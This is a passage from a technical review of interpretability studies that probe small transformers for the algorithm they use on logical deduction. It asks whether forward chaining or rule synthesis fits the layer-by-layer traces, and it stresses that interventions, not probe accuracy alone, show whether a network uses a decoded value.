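With half the tokens provable, the F1 score is 0.29 at $q = 0.2$, 0.50 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.67 at $q = 1$. The probe's threshold is fixed, so a general shift of the hidden states towards "provable" in deeper networks would raise F1 even if the states contained no more information. Reporting accuracy separately for provable and unprovable tokens would rule this out, as would reporting AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

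The given facts are another easy source of correct labels, since their tokens carry a "fact" marker from the input. If the network kept this marker in a form the output weights could read, it would score well on these tokens in any layer. Attention could then copy the marker to the same proposition in the rules by matching names, which would account for the first row of the table. Vompa and Tammet describe scoring all tokens and don't mention excluding facts.

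The probe should be scored on propositions that the network has to derive. Removing the tokens that state the facts would not be enough, because rules would still mention the same propositions. The scores should preferably be grouped by the round in which forward chaining first reaches each proposition, since shallow conclusions may otherwise dominate the average. In random RP problems, the number of provable propositions falls exponentially with depth, and choosing a deep query does not make the other propositions deep. The levels in LP problems may spread propositions more evenly across depths, but the distractor rules can create shorter proofs.

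These controls are still needed despite the training measures. The r2 pairs balance surface features against the answer to the query, not against the status of every other proposition. A cue such as the number of rules that conclude a proposition could therefore inflate the all-token F1 even if it doesn't distort accuracy on the query. A classifier given only such counts and whether the proposition is a fact would show how well these cues predict a proposition's status on the LP test problems.

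An untrained network put through the same alignment would provide another baseline. It needs to have the same number of layers as the trained network, because a high score could occur by chance in any layer, and a 128-layer network has sixteen times as many layers as an 8-layer one.

The most informative comparison would be between propositions first provable in the third round or later and unprovable propositions with similar counts of rules and mentions. If deeper networks separated these two groups better, neither the given facts nor simple counts could explain the improvement. This result would be much stronger evidence than a rise in F1 over all tokens that the networks derive intermediate conclusions.

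## Telling forward chaining from other algorithms by layer

Intermediate conclusions can be decodable in a network that doesn't use forward chaining, because other algorithms derive some of the same propositions, though in a different order and at a different pace. If each step takes about one layer, the layer at which each conclusion first becomes decodable should help identify the algorithm.

### One chain, three algorithms

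Suppose A is a fact, E is the query, and four single-premise rules link them in a chain through B, C and D, so that E has logical depth 4. Vompa and Tammet use this chain to illustrate rule synthesis. At one step per layer, the three algorithms would run as follows:

| After layer | Forward chaining: proved so far | Rule synthesis: new rules | Backward chaining: next to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | (none) | E |
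| 1 | A, B | A to C, B to D, C to E | D |
| 2 | A, B, C | A to D, B to E, A to E | C |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | (finished) | B |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, E | (finished) | A, a given fact |

Forward chaining leaves a staircase, with one more provable proposition after each layer. It needs about δ layers.

Rule synthesis joins neighbouring rules in layer 1. In layer 2 it joins "A to C" with "C to E", and applying the fact A to the result proves E. The longest rule doubles in length with each layer, so after $\ell$ layers it can span $2^\ell$ of the original rules. The query is within reach once $2^\ell \geq \delta$, which takes

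$$\ell = \lceil \log_2 \delta \rceil$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A chain of 64 rules would need 6 layers instead of 64. (This count fits the use of the fact into the last layer. If that step needs a layer of its own, the total rises by one.)

Synthesis can leave B, C and D unproved, because the rule "A to E" proves E without them. But a network could also apply A to "A to B", "A to C" and "A to D" as soon as it has those rules, and all the propositions would then become provable within about a layer of each other. A staircase is therefore better evidence of forward chaining than the presence of intermediate conclusions.

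Forward and backward chaining both reach the answer after layer 4 on this chain, so the timing of the answer can't distinguish them. Backward chaining works from the query towards the facts, so it marks D as needed after layer 1, before anything has shown that D is provable. A probe for provability could miss this. To detect it, a researcher would need a probe with different labels, such as whether a proposition could help to prove the query.

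A network could also chain forward from the facts and backward from the query at the same time. After layer 2, both chains have reached C, so the network could answer in about half the layers.

### The cost of several premises

Synthesis is wasteful even on a simple chain. In layer 2 it produces "A to D" and "B to E", which the proof of E doesn't need. This happens because the network can't determine early on which rules the proof will use. The waste is limited for single-premise rules, since 30 propositions, the maximum in Vompa and Tammet's training problems, allow only 30 × 29 = 870 of them.

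Rules with several premises get longer when a network combines them. For example, substituting "A and B to C" and "F and G to D" into "C and D to E" gives "A, B, F and G to E". If every rule has $p$ premises, a combined rule that spans $\delta$ rounds can have up to $p^\delta$ premises. For three premises and four rounds that is 81, although repeated propositions shorten the list. The number of rules also grows. If two rules conclude C and three conclude D, there are six ways to replace both premises, and a network has to keep all six until it has computed which one will work. If a rule can have any set of the other propositions as premises, 30 propositions allow about 16 billion rules.

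A solver that plans ahead to combine the right rules in the right order may never need long lists of premises. Some problems have a structure that makes this planning easy, but Vompa and Tammet point out that finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

Forward chaining avoids the problem because it never lengthens a rule. Backward chaining gets harder because it has to prove every premise and then combine the results. Sending those results back towards the query could take as many layers as the search, for a total of about 2δ.

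A network that can use synthesis should reach the answer in an early layer when each rule has one premise, but should need about δ layers when each rule has three.

### Traces at the query token

To test this, Vompa and Tammet applied the aligned probe to the query token after each layer of an 8-layer network. They had trained the network on rule-priority (RP) problems, whose rules have one to three premises, using all three of their changes to training. They evaluated it at depths 0 to 6 on problems whose rules all had one premise and on problems whose rules all had three. For each layer, they plotted the median and interquartile range of the confidence across problems.

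With one premise per rule, the bottom of that range converged by layer $\lceil \log_2 \delta \rceil$, which is layer 3 at depth 6. With three premises, convergence happened only when the layer number matched the depth, which is layer 6 at depth 6. The paper concludes that the one-premise traces support rule synthesis and the three-premise traces support forward chaining.

The comparison is a good one because the weights, the rotations and the logical depth are the same in both cases, so a poor alignment at some layer would probably affect both. The late convergence with three premises also counts against backward chaining that sends results back to the query. That algorithm could take 12 layers at depth 6, and the network has only 8.

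Shallower networks provide a second test, since a network with four layers can't carry out five rounds at one round per layer. These are Vompa and Tammet's accuracies in direct mode, averaged over three training runs:

| Depth | 2 layers, one premise (%) | 2 layers, three premises (%) | 4 layers, one premise (%) | 4 layers, three premises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 89.0 |
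| 3 | 84.8 | 65.4 | 95.4 | 77.8 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 63.8 | 93.4 | 70.3 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 91.8 | 65.1 |
| 6 | 85.5 | 59.1 | 92.3 | 60.3 |

The 4-layer network's accuracy hardly changes with depth when rules have one premise, but falls by almost 29 points when they have three, as expected if the network uses synthesis. However, the 2-layer network is also right about 85% of the time at every depth on one-premise problems. Two layers of doubling reach only four rules, so synthesis should have failed at depths 5 and 6. The 2-layer network's accuracy didn't drop at those depths, which suggests that it was using some cue unrelated to chain length. The same cue may explain part of the 4-layer network's accuracy.

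The effect of widening the networks depended on how many layers they had. At depth 5 with three premises, increasing the width from 128 to 512 raised the 4-layer network's accuracy from 63% to 72% and the 8-layer network's from 85% to 91%, but none of the gains in 8-layer networks were statistically significant. Vompa and Tammet take this as a sign that shallow networks fall back on synthesis, which has to keep track of more premises at once, while deeper ones can chain forward and don't need the extra width. With three runs per setting, a real gain in the 8-layer network could easily have gone undetected.

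The traces themselves have a more basic limitation. At the depths tested, the logarithm is hard to tell from a straight line:

| Depth | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lceil \log_2 \delta \rceil$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| $\lceil \delta/2 \rceil$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The two rows are identical from depth 2 to depth 6. The one-premise traces therefore fit a search from both ends, or forward chaining at two rounds per layer, as well as they fit rule synthesis. Both alternatives could also slow down when rules have more premises. The predictions first differ at depth 7 and are two layers apart at depth 12.

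Difficulty could also explain some of the contrast. At depth 6, similar 8-layer networks answered 95% of the one-premise problems correctly and 81% of the three-premise ones. When nearly a fifth of the answers are wrong, the 25th percentile of confidence is just above the values for the failed problems, so it would rise late under almost any algorithm.

Plotting provable queries separately would also help. A network might default to "unprovable" until it finds a proof. If so, it would be right about every unprovable query from the first layer, and only the provable queries would show how many layers a proof takes.

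### The looped network

A network that applies one layer repeatedly seems better suited to this kind of timing, because every pass performs the same operation. Vompa and Tammet traced their weight-tied model, which loops a single layer eight times, on problems of depth 6. Its answers converged before the sixth pass on RP problems, the kind it was trained on, but not until about the sixth pass on label-priority (LP) problems, which it had never seen.

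They read the early convergence on RP as a sign of shortcuts and the late convergence on LP as support for forward chaining. This is plausible, since a shortcut learned from RP should work on RP and fail on LP. But early convergence now has two explanations, rule synthesis in the 8-layer network and shortcuts in the looped one. The timing alone doesn't show which is right in either case.

The LP result is also surprising given their account of synthesis. They argue that synthesis is especially plausible on LP because its underlying rules all run from one level to the next. LP rules also have fewer premises, averaging 1.68 against 2.00 for RP. Both facts should make synthesis easier and convergence earlier, yet the looped network converged later. So when an answer appears depends on whether the problem resembles the training data, not only on the number of premises.

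With eight passes and a depth of 6, late convergence is also weak evidence for forward chaining, because any gradual process that finished near the end would converge at pass 6, 7 or 8. Traces at depths 2 and 4 on the same LP problems would be more informative, since forward chaining should finish those in about two and four passes.

### Why so many layers?

Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that their theory fits the main experiment badly. Forward chaining should need a number of layers proportional to the depth, but the number their networks needed seemed to grow exponentially. Rule synthesis could account for exponential work, but it wouldn't explain why extra layers helped so much more than extra attention heads. It also wouldn't explain why intermediate conclusions became decodable, since rule synthesis doesn't have to prove them.

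The word "exponential" may be too strong. The threshold for matching written reasoning covers depths 0 to 6 together, so it can't distinguish exponential growth from a large constant factor. Yao and colleagues, whose networks needed only linear growth, also give a theoretical reason why some growth is unavoidable.

The threshold also varies with the type of problem. For problems with up to 30 propositions, it was 16 layers on RP, 24 on LP* and 48 on LP. All three cover the same range of reasoning depths, so the number of rounds of deduction can't explain the difference. Many of the extra layers seem to be needed to make deduction reliable on unfamiliar types of problems.

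They suggest that a network need not learn a single classical algorithm, and that what it learns may lie between forward chaining and rule synthesis. For example, a network might use synthesis on some problems and forward chaining on others. It might run both at once in different attention heads and use the answer with the higher confidence. Or it might combine them in sequence. On the chain from A to E, it could first build the rules "A to C" and "C to E" and then chain forward through C, which would take three layers and leave B and D unproved.

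These possibilities would leave different traces, but a median over many problems can hide the difference. If half the problems converged at layer 3 and half at layer 6, the median might look like a gradual process that no single problem follows, while a histogram of convergence layers would show two peaks. For the combined version, a researcher could check whether C becomes decodable when B and D do not.

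A mixture of algorithms is a reasonable guess, but it's hard to refute because almost any trace fits some combination. It is a useful explanation only if it predicts which algorithm the network will use on each problem. Such predictions are possible for networks trained on other tasks.

### Backward chaining in a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a transformer that clearly uses backward chaining, and identified the conditions under which it uses another method. They trained the model, which has 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters, to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, followed by a goal node and the root, and the model must output the path from the root to the goal. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

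The first layer copies the start of each edge to the token for its end, so that one token holds the whole edge. A linear probe recovers both nodes from that token perfectly after layer 1, up from an F1 score of 0.11 before it. The model also copies the goal to the last token of the input. In each later layer, an attention head finds the edge that leads to the current node and retrieves that edge's start, moving the search one level up the tree, so five of these layers can climb five edges. Tests that replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from other trees supported this account for paths of up to five edges.

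Backward chaining suits this task because each node in a tree has only one parent. A search from the goal has only one path to follow, while a search from the root must choose a branch at every fork. Backward chaining lacks this advantage on Vompa and Tammet's random rules, since several rules can have the same conclusion. Their networks could well learn to search in a different direction.

For longer paths, Brinkmann and colleagues found two additional mechanisms. In the first, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting pieces of path at tokens that are no longer needed, such as commas. A linear probe recovered these pieces after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.8%. Replacing the pieces had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths. The second mechanism, in the last two layers, favours children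 of the current node that are not dead ends. A probe for those children scored 0% after layer 4, 48% after layer 5 and 98% after layer 6.

So one small network uses three methods, and path length largely determines which of them matter. This makes it more credible that the Horn-rule networks also use a mix of methods, but that interpretation still lacks a rule for when each method is used.

The intermediate results in this network appear at the last token and at commas, not at the tokens that name the nodes. Probing for each node's status only where the input mentions it could therefore have missed most of the search.

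### Composing steps before applying them

The closest parallel to rule synthesis is a task of tracking shuffled objects. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the order after each one. Before examining the models' internals, they worked out what results a linear probe should give at each layer under each of several possible algorithms.

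A step-by-step algorithm applies one rearrangement per layer, so the number of positions whose order is already decodable grows linearly with depth. An associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, then combines those, and so on. Like rule synthesis, it composes the steps before applying them to a starting state, so its reach doubles with every layer.

| After layer | Step by step: positions solved out of 100 | Associative: positions solved out of 100 |
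|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 7 | 7 | 100 |

The probes' accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any of the models. Some models matched the associative algorithm. Others first computed the parity of the final arrangement, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to reach, and used an associative procedure for the rest. In these models, probes could decode the parity several layers before they could decode the full order.

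The researchers also derived predictions for patching, which replaces hidden states to see whether the output changes. Every model that matched one algorithm on the probes matched the same one on patching, which makes the evidence more convincing than a probe curve alone. They still describe the signatures as necessary but not sufficient, because an algorithm they did not list could produce the same pattern.

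The result doesn't mean that transformers generally avoid working step by step. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and could not have handled 100 rearrangements at one per layer. Composing two rearrangements is also easy, because it produces another rearrangement of the same objects, whereas combined Horn rules can keep getting longer. Composing first therefore offers less advantage in Vompa and Tammet's task, and an 8-layer network has enough layers to chain forward at depths up to 6.

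Chance played a large part in whether a model learned the associative algorithm or the parity-based one, and changing only the order of the training data could switch the result. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-based one if they hadn't. Vompa and Tammet's query traces by premise count come from a single 8-layer network, so another training run could produce a different mixture.

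### Forward search in latent reasoning

*Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence for forward search, although the steps it studies are not layers. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a 4-layer transformer to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node in a directed graph. One version answers directly, another writes out a proof, and a third gets six blank "pause" tokens before answering. The two latent-reasoning versions feed the final hidden state back in as the next input six times, without turning it into text. All five were trained on paths of 3 to 6 edges and tested on paths of 7 to 12.

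Cheng and Zhang used representational similarity to compare the networks with a search algorithm. For each $d$, they listed the nodes that a forward search reaches in exactly $d$ steps. They tested whether pairs of problems with similar lists also had similar hidden states. In the latent versions, lists from later search steps matched later hidden states. No version showed a consistent match with a backward search from the two candidates.

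The latent versions also did best on the longer paths. One of them, which had to answer from its six latent states alone, kept its accuracy when given five or seven steps instead of six. It could solve paths of 12 edges in six steps, so some steps must cover more than one edge. Swapping latent states between problems supported the forward-chaining interpretation, because differences near the start of the graph affected the answer from early steps on, while differences further along affected it only at later steps.

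The direct version showed almost no match with forward search, but Cheng and Zhang compared only its last-layer states, at the end of the prompt and during the answer. If it had searched forward from layer to layer, this comparison could have missed the earlier stages. Stronger evidence against forward chaining comes from a test in which they changed how many edges led into each candidate without changing the correct answer. The direct version's accuracy changed substantially, so it had evidently learned to use that count as a shortcut. With only four layers, it also had less room for a search of up to six steps than Vompa and Tammet's 8-layer networks.

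### Layer number is a poor clock

All these predictions depend on how much a network does in one layer, and nothing in training sets that amount. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues studied this in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (2026), using artificial languages whose sentences come from a four-level hierarchy of rules. The best way to predict the next word in such a language is known, and it works up the hierarchy and back down in seven steps.

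Their 8-layer transformers followed this pattern fairly closely. In transformers of other depths, the pattern remained but spread out over the available layers, if there were enough layers for the computation. They describe this as the networks stretching the same computation. The evidence is the overall shape of a curve showing how similarly a network represents translated sentences at each layer, so it doesn't establish that every step stretches equally. But it is good reason not to equate one layer with one step.

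Stretching could explain part of the puzzle about depth in Vompa and Tammet's networks. A 48-layer network might spread six rounds of forward chaining over most of its layers, using several for each round. Vompa and Tammet similarly suggest that deep networks may distribute a single deduction across layers. Stretching alone would not explain why the extra layers improve accuracy, though repeated deductions might.

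It also weakens the match between layer 6 and depth 6 in the 8-layer network. If a network spreads its hardest training problems over all its layers, answers at depth 6 will appear near layer 8 whatever algorithm it uses. The aligned probe can also place a conclusion at too early or too late a layer.

Relative timing survives better. Suppose a network spends $c$ layers on preparation and stretches its algorithm evenly by a factor $a$. The answer to a query of depth δ should then become decodable at about

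$$\ell = c + a\delta \quad \text{or} \quad \ell = c + a\log_2\delta$$

for forward chaining and rule synthesis respectively. Going from depth 3 to 6 and from 6 to 12 adds $3a$ and then $6a$ layers under forward chaining, but $a$ layers each time under synthesis. The comparison doesn't require knowing $a$ or $c$. It needs a network that is accurate at depth 12, which rules out the 8-layer ones, but the 128-layer network may be good enough.

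The order of intermediate conclusions can be compared in the same spirit. Cheng and Zhang devised a score called diagonality for their latent steps, and it would work equally well for layers. For each stage of a proposed algorithm, it ranks the layers by how well they match that stage. It then compares three totals: $S_{\text{top}}$ picks the best layer for each stage freely, $S_{\text{static}}$ uses one layer for all stages, and $S_{\text{fwd}}$ picks a layer for each stage but may never move back to an earlier one. The score is

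$$\text{diagonality} = \frac{S_{\text{fwd}} - S_{\text{static}}}{S_{\text{top}} - S_{\text{static}}}$$

Uneven gaps between the matching layers don't lower the score. Three rounds of forward chaining score 1 whether they best match layers 1, 2 and 3 or layers 2, 3 and 7. The score ignores how strong the matches are, so weak matches in the right order can score highly. It also can't distinguish forward chaining from a version of synthesis that proves nearby propositions first, because both reach deeper conclusions later. Distinguishing them requires comparing the spacing between conclusions as well as their order.

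The languages that Doshi and colleagues use also allow a shortcut that goes all the way down the hierarchy in one step. Translated sentences should look most alike in the middle layers if a network uses the full algorithm, and in the second-to-last layer if it uses the shortcut. Both patterns appeared in trained networks, depending on the amount of training data and how often sentences mixed the two languages. The same architecture could therefore learn either algorithm, and the relative depth at which similarity peaked was enough to tell them apart.

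## Whether the network uses what the probe decodes

The layer at which a conclusion becomes decodable can help identify an algorithm, but only if that conclusion contributes to the answer. A network might encode C's status in its hidden states and still compute its answer about D without using it.

### From decodable to used

The argument for forward chaining in the Horn-rule networks is that a network running this algorithm must represent intermediate conclusions such as C before it can derive D, and a probe finds such conclusions in the hidden states.

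As a deduction this is invalid, because it applies a rule backwards. Given "A to B" and the fact B, forward chaining would not conclude A. The argument can still be good evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. With $F$ for "the network runs forward chaining" and $T$ for the trace,

$$\frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(\text{not } F \mid T)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(T \mid \text{not } F)}$$

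Suppose $F$, the hypothesis that the network chains forward, has a prior probability of 50%, and that networks that chain forward would produce the trace 90% of the time. If networks that don't chain forward would produce it 60% of the time, finding the trace raises the probability of $F$ only to 60%. If they would produce it 5% of the time, the probability rises to about 95%. So the argument is strong only if there is good reason to think that a network that doesn't chain forward would be unlikely to produce the trace.

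A probe can decode a conclusion that doesn't contribute to the network's answer. The conclusion may be a by-product, since forward chaining derives everything that follows from the facts. If the query in the small problem from the beginning were B instead of D, one round would settle it, and C and D would not affect the answer even though the network had derived them. A conclusion may also serve a different output, which is a real possibility in networks that learn to write proofs as well as to answer directly. Or the probe may detect something that only correlates with what the network uses, such as the number of rules that conclude C.

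To find out whether the network uses what a probe decodes, a researcher has to change part of a hidden state while the network is running and check whether the output changes as it should under the proposed algorithm. Probing can't replace this test. In the tree-search network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, for example, the decodable pieces of path affected the output only when the path was long.

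### Decodable quotients that do not reach the answer

The clearest example of unused information comes from arithmetic. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a single digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero on the right. In base 16, the number 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The answer is therefore 15 for $D = 0$ and for $D = 1$, and 00 for $D = 2$. One formula covers every case:

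$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod $B$" means the remainder after division by $B$. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder mod $B$. As with forward chaining, researchers know the exact intermediate results for every input, so they can probe for them.

Darade and Thorat trained three main networks, each with ten layers, from different random starting points. The numbers ran from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from training.

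Darade and Thorat used linear regressions as probes and scored them by $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variation that the probe explains on new examples. As a control, they tried to predict each quantity directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$. They number the layers from zero.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | $R^2$ from hidden states | $R^2$ from the raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Digit-position token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
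| $N/B^D$ | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Output token, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in the order the formula uses them, and simple correlations with the input explain only part of the scores. Without further tests, the network would appear to work through the formula.

A comparison with untrained networks weakens that reading. Probes could already decode the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for the quotients, compared with 89% for the final answer. Much of what the probes found at the digit-position token therefore came from the architecture and the encoding of the input.

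Darade and Thorat then tested whether the answer depended on the quotients. They ran the network on one problem, but in every layer they replaced what the output tokens read from the digit-position token with what those tokens would have read there in another problem, the donor. They left the other connections unchanged.

Suppose the original problem is $N = 255$, $B = 16$, $D = 1$, with the answer 15, and the donor has $N = 100$ instead. The donor's quotient is 100/16 = 6.25, so its answer is 06. If the output tokens take the quotient from the digit-position token, the network should now answer 06. If they take only $D$, which is the same in both problems, it should still answer 15.

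| Donor differs only in | Network gives the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The number, $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| The base, $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| The digit position, $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotients depend on all three inputs, but replacing them with quotients for another number or base made no difference. The network therefore used the digit-position token only as a source of $D$ for its answer. The test covers every route by which that token could matter. The token came last in the prompt, and information in these networks passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the output tokens could have used its state.

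The near-perfect transfer of $D$ shows that the procedure can change the answer. Without that result, the zeros for $N$ and $B$ might have meant only that the replacement didn't work.

Darade and Thorat also blocked the output tokens from reading the digit-position token at selected layers. Blocking this at layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it at layers 1 to 9 cut accuracy to 35.06%. Layer 1 reads the output of layer 0, before the quotients are most decodable. The blocking results are weaker evidence than the replacements, since the quotients were already highly decodable in the early layers.

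To see how the answer does form, they searched for a small set of attention connections that could produce it on their own. About a fifth of the candidate connections preserved 93.4% accuracy. $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel mostly separately through these connections to the output tokens, where they combine.

Darade and Thorat acknowledge that what the output tokens do with the three inputs remains unknown. Those tokens might well divide $N$ by $B^D$ and round down. A network can therefore run the algorithm that a probe suggests without using the copy of the intermediate result that the probe found. To explain the unused copy, Darade and Thorat point out that every token passes through the same weights, so a computation that the output tokens need may also happen at other tokens.

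### Influential states that a probe barely reads

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. An additional token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the network takes its answer from that token.

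Researchers paired an image of two objects with a copy that lacked one of them, and moved hidden states between the model's runs on the two images. In one experiment, they moved the state of the object that appears in both images. In the middle layers, this changed the answer for the one-object image from one to two, and the reverse swap changed two to one. The swap should have had no effect if the state described only the object itself, so the state evidently contained something about the total number of objects.

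Linear probes could recover the count from object patches only weakly at those layers. By the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but swapping the patches no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the last layers.

Part of this follows from the design. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so the object patches cannot affect its output after the last layer. The middle-layer result is more surprising, but it rests on a single trained network and 20 pairs of images. When Huang and Chang started from three objects and removed two, restoring the remaining object's original state raised the count from one to two but never to three. An imprecise record of the total would explain both this and the weak probe scores.

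The layer where a quantity is easiest to decode may not be the layer where it affects the answer, which matters when using layers to infer the order of a network's computations. In this network the two were several layers apart, and which came first differed between the two kinds of token.

### Probe directions that fail to steer

Large language models provide further examples, though they are harder to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, as it added numbers of up to six digits. In 27 + 15, the units add up to 12, so the tens column receives a carry of 1, which makes the answer 42 instead of 32.

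At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the incoming carry with 71% accuracy in an early version of the model and 74% in the fully trained one. Always guessing the more common value would have given 57%. Dalton then moved the hidden state along the probe's direction to where it would normally be for the opposite carry. If the model used this direction, the move should have made answers like 32 more likely. Compared with equally large moves in random directions, it changed the odds by less than half a percent in both versions.

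Two broader interventions did little better. One learned which part of the hidden state to exchange between problems, and selected about half of it. It produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the early version and 12.5% for the final version. The other copied the complete hidden states of eight tokens and never produced the predicted answer.

Olmo may still use carries. The probes were only moderately accurate, and the carry might be spread over more tokens or layers than Dalton changed. In 15 pairs of naturally written solutions, copying hidden states raised the odds of the predicted digit by 23% to 46%, although Dalton treats that result as exploratory. The main reason for caution is that no carry intervention worked reliably. Darade and Thorat's negative results were informative because they had successfully transferred $D$, and Dalton has no comparable success.

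Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, report a similar failure with much more accurate probes. They examined a network of 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two hidden states. Their probes were about 90% accurate at decoding properties such as rule violations in a Sudoku or the validity of a path. Removing the probes' directions harmed performance no more than removing random directions. Yet setting either hidden state to zero throughout clearly reduced accuracy on Sudoku, so the network was using information in those states that the probes' directions did not isolate.

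In the mazes, both hidden states contained decodable information about the path. Rodrigues and Kang separately replaced each state with the corresponding state from another maze, between step four and the last step. Only one of the replacements made much difference, and probe accuracy could not have shown which one would.

A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe that reads truthfulness from Google's Gemma-2-9B. They rewrote the model's hidden states as sums of features from a large learned dictionary, then listed the features the probe weighted most and the features that most affected whether the model answered "True" or "False". The two lists shared only about 12% of their entries.

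Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Choosing the features on one half of the data and testing them on the other narrowed the gap to 12.2% versus 8.5%. Still, the probe drew on a mix of features, and its accuracy did not show how much of that mix the model used.

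### Probes that found working parts

Other studies have used probes to find values that a network does depend on. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* (ICML) started from programs in RASP-L, a small language whose basic operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Each program's intermediate results provided a list of quantities to probe for, much as forward chaining provides a list of conclusions. For several algorithms, these quantities were linearly decodable, and interventions showed that the directions the probes found were crucial for high accuracy.

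The Sudoku and maze probes failed this kind of test. Passing it is strong evidence that those parts of the hidden states matter, although the same directions may hold other information that would also be removed. A stricter test would replace one intermediate value with another and check whether the network outputs the exact answer that the program predicts.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a language model that reasons in six hidden vectors instead of in text. On three-step maths problems, the logit lens showed the intermediate calculations, and swapping vectors between problems confirmed that the third and fifth vectors stored the two intermediate results. This case resembles the Horn-rule work because the logit lens works much like the aligned probe.

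*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require guessing the algorithm first. The method rewrites a trained transformer as a RASP program, then uses interventions to reduce it to a small part that is sufficient. For small transformers that can handle longer inputs than they saw in training, the method often produces simple, readable programs.

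The 128-layer Horn-rule network lost the least accuracy on problems deeper than those in its training data. If greater logical depth is comparable to greater length, this makes it the most promising place to look for a clean algorithm.

These positive results mean that a decoded intermediate conclusion is worth following up. But probe scores don't distinguish the values the network uses from those it doesn't. One probe decoded a quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, even though the answer didn't depend on that quotient. In each case, interventions established whether the network used the decoded value.

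### Two other explanations of the Horn-rule traces

Vompa and Tammet describe their conclusions as interpretations of empirical evidence and leave causal tests to future work. But the design of their networks limits what the traces could mean, and it suggests two explanations that they do not discuss, one based on by-products and the other on written proofs.

No later layer attends to the last layer's hidden states, so the final state at the C in "B to C" can't affect either the direct answer or a written proof. Even if a probe accurately decodes C's provability from that state, this part of the trace can only be a by-product.

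Earlier layers have deadlines too. Suppose the network has $L$ layers, completes at most one round of deduction per layer, and has to answer the query D. The token that produces the answer could combine A and C in the last layer, so C must be available after layer $L - 1$ at the latest. B must be available after layer $L - 2$. In general, a conclusion that comes $k$ rounds before the query has to be in place by layer

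$$\ell = L - k$$

If each round takes one layer, an 8-layer network with a query at depth 6 must have the first round's conclusions by the end of layer 3, because they come five rounds before the query. A first-round conclusion that first appears in layer 5 is too late to help. If a round takes more than one layer, the deadlines are earlier. A score over all tokens, such as the rising F1, doesn't distinguish conclusions that arrive in time from those that arrive too late. Distinguishing them would also require knowing the layer where each conclusion first appears, which the alignment may not show accurately.

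The last layers have to learn to write the query's status in the direction that the output weights read. They apply the same weights to the C in "B to C", so they may write C's status in that direction too, to no effect. This could explain why provability is readable in final states that nothing uses. Darade and Thorat suggest the same mechanism for their unused quotients. It would affect the aligned probe in particular, because the calibration data consist largely of problem tokens, and the rotation would then match earlier layers to final states that are mostly by-products.

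Shortcuts could spread in the same way. If a network estimated the query's provability partly from the number of rules that conclude it, shared weights might apply that count to every other proposition. Provability would then become partly decodable across the problem statement without any chaining. The query's own type embedding limits this explanation, because the network could learn to process the query differently from the other tokens.

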